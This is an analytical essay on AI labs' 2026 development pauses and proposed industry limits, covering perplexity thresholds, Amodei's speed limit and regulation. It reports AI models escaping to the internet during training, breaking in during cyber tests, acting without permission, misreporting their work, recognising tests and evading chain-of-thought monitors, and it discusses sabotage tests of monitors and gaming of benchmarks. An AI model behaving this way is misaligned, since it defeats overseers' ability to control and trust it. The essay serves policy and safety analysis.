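A lab that stops can use the time to make its models safer. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued in September that slowing down by even a year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. One company can't delay the whole industry by a year, but it can take more time over its own model.

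A lab that stops might also persuade others to stop. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says he tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to explain this to the companies they turned down. He claims those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the post, likes the method but objects that Anthropic also races to build more powerful AI, which encourages others to race. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators in September, but this is only weak evidence that rivals would copy a long pause, because letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up months of progress.

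Amodei considers a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out.

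A lab has good reason to stop, even alone, when its own model might cause harm without being asked to, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make that harm any less likely. The case for stopping is weaker when the risk is misuse and attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Even then, someone outside the lab should confirm that the help is available.

### What the labs stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work or held back models several times in 2026 without waiting for their rivals.

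| When | What the lab stopped | What prompted it | What ended it, or would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of a Mythos-class model | The model's cyber abilities | Classifiers that Anthropic judged strong enough |
| Summer, for several weeks | Anthropic: some riskier training environments | Break-ins by its models during cyber tests | Anthropic resumed after improving its safeguards |
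| August, for two weeks | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| August, until the 28th | OpenAI: its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The same | Smaller runs to check the safeguards |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training, tests and tool use for its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | OpenAI cut the models off from the internet |
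| Late September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |
| November to at least January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No incident | Progress on security and alignment that satisfies Anthropic |
| Still in force on 30 November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Weak misuse classifiers | Better classifiers |

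OpenAI's August pause had some basis in its framework's requirements for Critical models. Most of the other stops seem to have been decisions managers made at the time. Those decisions are evidence that the companies were willing to stop, but they don't commit anyone to stopping again.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the August work caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. A significant number of Astra tasks had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems.

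These changes didn't prevent the September escape, but they probably made it less serious. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, whereas in July OpenAI took days to notice the attack. But OpenAI then took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm.

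OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which can halt a model within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The monitoring model can also trigger a halt itself, and if Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to the frontier research models it covers until it works again (The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*). This should make future stops faster and less disruptive, since OpenAI can halt one task without shutting down the rest.

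### What changed between GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and inaccurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it "didn't quite meet the bar". She described a trade-off between making a model persistent enough to finish hard tasks and keeping it within its authority.

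OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after spending nearly two months on stronger safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI released the model with the strongest safeguards the company had used so far.

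The clearest improvement was therefore in the protection around the model. Inaccurate reporting had helped to stop GPT-6.1, and GPT-6.2 did worse on one measure of it than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1, but this comparison can't show that. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met OpenAI's standard or OpenAI lowered it.

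### Anthropic's delay and what its rivals did

Anthropic's delay to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, is unusual because no incident prompted it. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said it would last at least six weeks. More than 100 additional staff, including some of the most senior people working on capabilities, were moving to safety and security work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

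Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay could halve its lead. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough. The company had already included the delay among the risks to investors in its October filing for a stock market listing. The post takes this as a sign that the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. An embedded evaluator could verify the delay by checking the company's plans.

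Customers may barely have noticed the delay, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei's announcement. Investors weren't put off either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported, although some of that rise probably came from index funds, which had to buy the shares that day. OpenAI also seems to have stayed competitive despite its pauses. It claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new Astra scored 5.5 points more than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5 per cent of the cost.

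The longest of these stops may have set the company back more. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. So two of the industry's richest companies can apparently withstand a stop of a few weeks, but nobody has tested a year-long pause.

Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical account of Amodei's proposals. The day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress, Constantin notes. A lab that stops alone has reason to fear that rivals will continue like this. But the releases don't show that Google broke its own rules, because its models may have met its requirements, and it did restrict early access to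 the first of them.

Meta also delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Zuckerberg cited the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. His example supports leaving the decision to each company only if every company would make the same choice.

### What the labs' own staff want

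By late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories wanted a slowdown that would also bind their employers' competitors, and their employers said they wanted the same. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's wording, Axios reported.

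Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly and called on other employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He also wrote that senior people expressed more fear in private than to the press. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

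The most serious claims were anonymous. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios investigation published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources. They described unreleased models that hid their reasoning or gave false explanations to satisfy monitors, and tests in which the models were difficult or impossible to control.

Some sources in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep the most capable models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as OpenAI's prototype had shown at Hugging Face.

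Because the sources are unnamed, readers can't tell what each person saw directly or how many colleagues agree. Part of their account matches OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card, which also reports a model that had become better at evading monitors. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* emphasises their fear that executives would put profit before safety, which is harder to check. The pauses are evidence against that fear, but both companies could afford them. Both companies also told Axios that safety concerns might slow their releases.

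Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Lawmakers could ask named witnesses what they had seen themselves and what they had only heard from colleagues.

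## Should all labs be bound by one standard?

In late November 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed industry-wide rules like those their employees had petitioned for. In a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI argues that careful labs will be at a disadvantage without such rules. The proposals differ on what to measure and who could stop a lab.

### What the proposals would limit

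Jakub Pachocki set out OpenAI's proposal for labs to agree on a limit to development in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. The limit would use a measurement that all labs can track. Labs would also agree on a concrete advance in understanding and monitoring AI that they must make before going beyond it, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then agree on the next limit.

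Altman and Brockman followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and to raise the limit as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They would keep a limit even on a perfectly aligned AI, because people might not be able to control something far beyond their understanding. A better monitor could therefore lift Pachocki's limit without lifting theirs. Mint reports that Altman expects monitoring and alignment to determine the pace at first, but thinks society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

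In his essay of the same day, Amodei calls for a law that would let regulators block a model. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were also considering a body of their own, modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. Experts would assess high-risk models and the industry would pay, according to 정 (2026), in *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다*, a Korean report that draws on the *Financial Times*. FINRA can discipline brokers because US law requires most of them to join. Without similar legal backing, an AI body could do little about a lab that chose to leave.

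| Proposal | What it limits | What lifts the limit | Who enforces it | Who backs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | Development past an agreed score | A stated advance in understanding and monitoring models | The labs, by mutual commitment | Altman; Microsoft supports publishing scores |
| Altman and Brockman | How far AI surpasses people | Better safeguards and greater human abilities | Shared standards, with independent evaluation | OpenAI |
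| Amodei | Training, internal use and release of models past set thresholds | Safety that matches the model's abilities | Regulators with power to block | Anthropic |
| Industry body | High-risk models | Assessment by experts | A body the industry pays for | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed it |

### How perplexity works

Pachocki's suggested measurement is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Testers look at the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8:

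log-perplexity = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.77

Perplexity is e raised to that power, or about 2.15. On average, the model was roughly as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0, so lower is better. OpenAI runs the test on text the model hasn't seen in training.

The table gives Pachocki's log-perplexity figures. The middle two columns follow from them by arithmetic, with the probability as a geometric average.

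| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Ability Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful chains of thought |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| The range ahead | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in what models can do. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He sees this as a reason to use the measure, because a test of hacking or biology can detect only the dangers its designers thought of. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

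Pachocki also worries about speed. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year when the model at 0.76 began to solve them one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring probably wouldn't keep up. OpenAI's scores already improved much faster in 2026. The company attributes most of that to earlier research and investment in computing, though AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models.

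The mathematics results are weaker evidence for perplexity than they may appear. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi), Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account but points out that many things about the models were improving at once. Better prediction may have caused the change or just coincided with it.

### Why labs' scores are hard to compare

Labs divide text into tokens in different ways. One might treat "unbreakable" as a single token, while another splits it into "un", "break" and "able". Once a model has seen "un" and "break", it can easily guess "able", and easy guesses lower the average. With invented figures, suppose two labs test their models on the same text:

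lab A: 1,300 tokens × 0.76 = 988

lab B: 1,600 tokens × 0.62 = 992

The two labs' models predict the whole text almost equally well in total, with lab A's very slightly better. But lab B's model scores far better per token, so under a per-token limit of 0.68, lab B would have to stop while lab A carried on.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to a simple per-token limit. Three OpenAI researchers, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right that it is easy, since labs could divide the total by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on how they divide it into tokens. If the text in the example were 5,000 bytes long, lab A would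 score 0.285 bits per byte and lab B 0.286. Part of Davidmanheim's complaint was that rivals shouldn't have to explain why a rule offered in good faith would be unfair to them.

The choice of text is a harder problem. Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's internal code, and a lab that trained mostly on code would do better on such a test than one that trained more on books or conversation. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because OpenAI gave it access to the test data and the two companies divide text into tokens the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, called that access a special case and said labs would need other test data. A neutral body could keep a varied, secret collection of text and test every lab's model on it.

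Publishing scores would be useful even before labs could compare them, because a sudden fall in a lab's scores would show outsiders that it was speeding up. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports Altman's complaint that labs don't understand enough about one another's work. METR's Ajeya Cotra welcomed OpenAI's figures and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Anthropic had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote. He thought securities law might be part of the reason, since Anthropic had just listed its shares and was in a quiet period until 14 December.

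### What a limit on perplexity would miss

The most serious objection is that a limit on a model's score would miss improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity. In OpenAI's own graph, according to thezvi, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress in between, including the move to reasoning models, came from training after pretraining. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed all of it.

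Pachocki proposes limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so he doesn't claim that perplexity is enough. But the limits would have to depend heavily on those other measurements, and he hasn't said what they should be. They might well be the tests of hacking and research ability that labs already use, with all the problems those tests have.

Labs could also game the measure. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argued that a lab could easily worsen its score while barely reducing the abilities it cared about. For example, a lab might train its model to be bad at predicting one kind of text it knew was in the test. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures would be even easier to game, though he agreed that deliberately doing badly on a known dataset would be trivial. Keeping the test data secret would make this harder.

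*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a model with lower perplexity isn't always more accurate, either. Suppose two models answer four yes-or-no questions. One gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 each time, so it gets all four right with a log-perplexity of 0.51. The other gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 three times and 0.4 once, so it gets one wrong but has a lower log-perplexity of 0.27. This would be a serious flaw in a ranking of similar models, but it matters less for detecting a large advance.

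Some text is unpredictable, so the score has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.60, GPT-3.5 would have had 0.39 of avoidable error, and GPT-4 would have removed 0.08 of it, or about a fifth. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 0.06 of 0.16, more than a third. Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps as models approach the floor, so later limits would need to be closer together.

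Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing power that labs use. Regulators can measure this by counting chips, without agreeing on a theory of intelligence. But a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. If labs learned to train the same model with half the chips, a cap on computing power would allow twice as much progress as intended, but a limit on perplexity would be unaffected.

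### Making progress wait for better monitoring

Today, a lab can train a more powerful model when it has the money, chips and research ideas. Under Pachocki's rule, it would also need a result in safety research. PYMNTS notes that he did not set a first limit or a date. He has also not yet specified the milestone beyond the type of achievement it would be.

A usable milestone needs a test that a lab can fail. For monitoring, outside testers could help a model attempt sabotage, much as Hubinger suggested, and see whether the monitor catches every attempt. Catching all 59 of 59 varied attempts would be good evidence that the monitor misses fewer than one in 20 attempts of that kind, by the same arithmetic as for Heron's 300 clean runs (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). The test would also need a limit on false alarms.

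To test interpretability methods, outside auditors could examine 20 models, some with planted objectives, and try to identify which had them and what they were. The labs could agree on a pass mark before anyone built the models. Passing would not prove that the methods work on dangers that arise naturally, but the test would be a clearer standard than a general promise to understand models better.

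Letting a lab certify its own result would be unwise, since a pass would allow it to train the model it wanted. An outside group such as METR has the skills but depends on labs for access. A government agency could demand access but would have to compete with the labs for staff. The best arrangement may be for an agency to choose the assessors and for a second group to repeat the test.

The labs would also have to decide whether one lab's success lifts the limit for that lab alone or for every lab. Pachocki writes of "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior", which could mean one lab's ability or the whole field's. If one lab's success lifted the limit for everyone, a lab with poor monitoring could benefit from a rival's work. If each lab had to succeed with its own models, labs would have more reason to do the research, but they might keep successful methods to themselves. A rule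 could require each lab to succeed separately and to publish its method.

If no lab reached the milestone, Pachocki's rule would keep the limit in place indefinitely. Stein-Perlman thinks this is likely, because researchers know of no way to get strong evidence that going further is safe and probably won't find one soon. An indefinite limit may be right if nobody can tell whether more powerful models are safe, but the labs would face growing pressure, particularly from investors, to weaken the milestone.

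A long wait is also risky because researchers could keep finding better training methods without using them on a model past the limit. If those methods doubled efficiency each year, the first lab to resume after three years could get eight times as much from the same chips. Stein-Perlman raises this problem and suggests that if China stole those methods, any slowdown would probably end suddenly. A limit on finished models would therefore work better if it also covered some of the research behind them.

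### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei would require a lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait. The delay is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement, and to give researchers time to study each new model.

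Under a 90-day wait, a lab could use a new model to help build the next one at most four times a year. A 60-day wait would allow six rounds, and the 14-day wait Anthropic is testing on itself would allow 26. Constantin notes that Anthropic has also acknowledged meeting its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research, so the danger is already real for the company.

Current progress is slower than these limits. Claude Mythos Preview came 134 days after Opus 4.5, a rate of fewer than three rounds a year. The waiting period would help against a sudden rush of much shorter rounds, but it would do less to slow the present pace, since a lab could keep using its older models while it waited. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, made this complaint in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), arguing that the industry could still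 get dangerously close to full self-improvement. A lab might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, unless the regulator added them together.

The rest of Amodei's plan relies on regulators. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). They would have to assess a model's risks when they began training it and when they began using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would check for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release if its safety hadn't kept up with its abilities. Amodei prefers this to caps on computing power, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposes no specific thresholds and would let a qualified agency set them.

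Neither Amodei nor Pachocki, therefore, gives the number that is hardest to set. The main difference is that Amodei's plan names someone who could refuse to let a lab proceed. If a lab thought it had met Pachocki's milestone and its rivals disagreed, the rivals would have no way to stop it.

Even with that power, a regulator might not know when to use it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They fear that labs would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Mowshowitz doubts that lawmakers can write a risk-report requirement that companies couldn't get round. He notes in thezvi that Anthropic already maintains one safety framework for Californian law and another as its own policy. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring a lab to show that a model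 is safe, and refusing permission when the evidence is unclear. That would make the law much stricter, and more like the rules for approving new drugs.

### The case against a common rule

Mark Zuckerberg thinks companies already have good reasons to make AI safe, because customers can switch to a competitor and people who are harmed can sue. 정 reports that Zuckerberg doesn't oppose independent evaluation, but doesn't want the whole industry to follow the same rules at the same pace.

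The argument against a single standard is serious while nobody knows which safety methods will last. In 2025, a common standard might well have required labs to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, and they would all have had the same problem when models became harder to monitor. If labs use different methods, one may discover something the others missed. Courts can also respond to harms that no rule anticipated, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the company that knows most about the model a financial reason to be careful.

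Lawsuits work best when a company can pay for the damage. If a company worth $1 trillion risked causing $5 trillion of harm, it could lose at most a fifth of that amount. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that no payment can make up for a catastrophe, so regulation has to come first. Competition is also a weak check when the victim isn't a customer, as in the Medicare breach. Amodei would keep liability and add regulation, with no immunity for companies that follow the rules.

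Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive as of September, was also wary of a uniform slowdown. He has a financial interest in the question, since Nvidia sells more chips when labs build more. But a uniform rule would slow a lab with good safeguards as much as one with poor safeguards. Pachocki's and Amodei's plans avoid this problem only if a lab can go faster by meeting the safety requirement.

Elon Musk agrees that AI should slow down, but he distrusts a shared body led by the largest labs. The tokenizer problem gives his concern some support, even though his distrust is easy to discount because he competes with OpenAI and has sued it. If labs had adopted a limit per token, OpenAI's measure would have unintentionally put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Small companies with no seat on the body might not notice such a problem until they had to obey the rule.

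David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that bind them to suit themselves. Large labs can do this by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of a lab's revenue if it earned $50 billion, but half if it earned $100 million. OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, about three times as much. According to the *Financial Times*, both were trying to prevent excessive regulation and to gain influence over the rules.

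The companies also had a commercial reason to favour some rules. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, called it "very suspicious timing" to ask for a slowdown as cheaper Chinese models caught up, though she believes the companies are also worried about safety. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe warned against letting them form a "safety cartel".

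Developers of open models have particular reason to worry about Amodei's approach. A law that requires safeguards to match a model's abilities will be stricter for models whose users can remove the safeguards. This stricter treatment reflects a real difference in risk, but it could also protect closed labs from their cheapest competitors. A limit on perplexity would apply equally to open and closed models, and anyone could check it if the developer had published the model's weights from before later training.

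Companies can also capture a regulator by persuading it to ask for too little. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with much of Amodei's essay but objected that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill. The bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only if they posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had already noted that Anthropic's support for regulation led to accusations of capture. Bullock's complaint is almost the opposite of Sacks's, because Bullock thinks Anthropic has worked for weaker regulation than its chief executive calls for. Amodei has since promised to make his principles one of his top priorities, and the bills Anthropic supports in 2027 should show whether Bullock is right.

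Lawmakers can reduce the risk of capture while keeping a common standard. They could exempt small developers, stop labs from choosing their own assessors, and publish the reasons for each decision. These steps wouldn't satisfy Zuckerberg, who objects to the common pace itself.

### From a voluntary accord to a law

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Altman says the labs also agreed to establish standards and best practices, and he thinks perplexity could help with that. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it, which is probably why companies that disagree about a common pace could all sign.

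Labs could make firmer promises to one another, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) treats this as a risk labs must manage. Amodei wrote in September that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Altman thought labs could start coordinating without an antitrust exemption, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. They may both be right, because an agreement to publish scores is much less likely to cause legal trouble than an agreement to stop training.

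The FRONTIER Act, one of several options before Congress in early December, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo annual audits. The strictest rules would apply only to companies that had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Assessors licensed by the Commerce Department would judge whether those companies' frameworks kept catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when the companies used models internally. This goes further than checking that a company follows its own rules.

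Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wants government agencies themselves to review the most advanced models. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter, amuseonx worries that a shortage of licensed assessors could delay new companies almost as effectively as a ban. The bill's drafters seem to have foreseen this, since it would have the Government Accountability Office check the market for assessors every year. A much stricter bill, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place.

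These plans also differ on whether a national standard should be a minimum or the only rule. The White House wants a national framework to replace the growing number of state laws, and the FRONTIER Act would override some of them. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas. A single rule would be cheaper to follow, but if Congress made it too weak, California couldn't impose a stricter one.

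Democrats won control of Congress in November, and according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, this makes a law more likely. But bills that the outgoing Congress doesn't pass by early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump, who has called talk of AI endangering humanity a "HOAX", could veto whatever the new Congress passes. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models, but only if companies volunteer them.

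International efforts are at an earlier stage. In September, Altman told the UN Security Council that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would remain under human control, The Tribune reports in *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. The United States and China can each veto the Council's resolutions, so a binding rule would need both governments' consent. Amodei wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Doing both may be hard, because China would have to accept limits proposed by a country that is openly trying to stay ahead of it.
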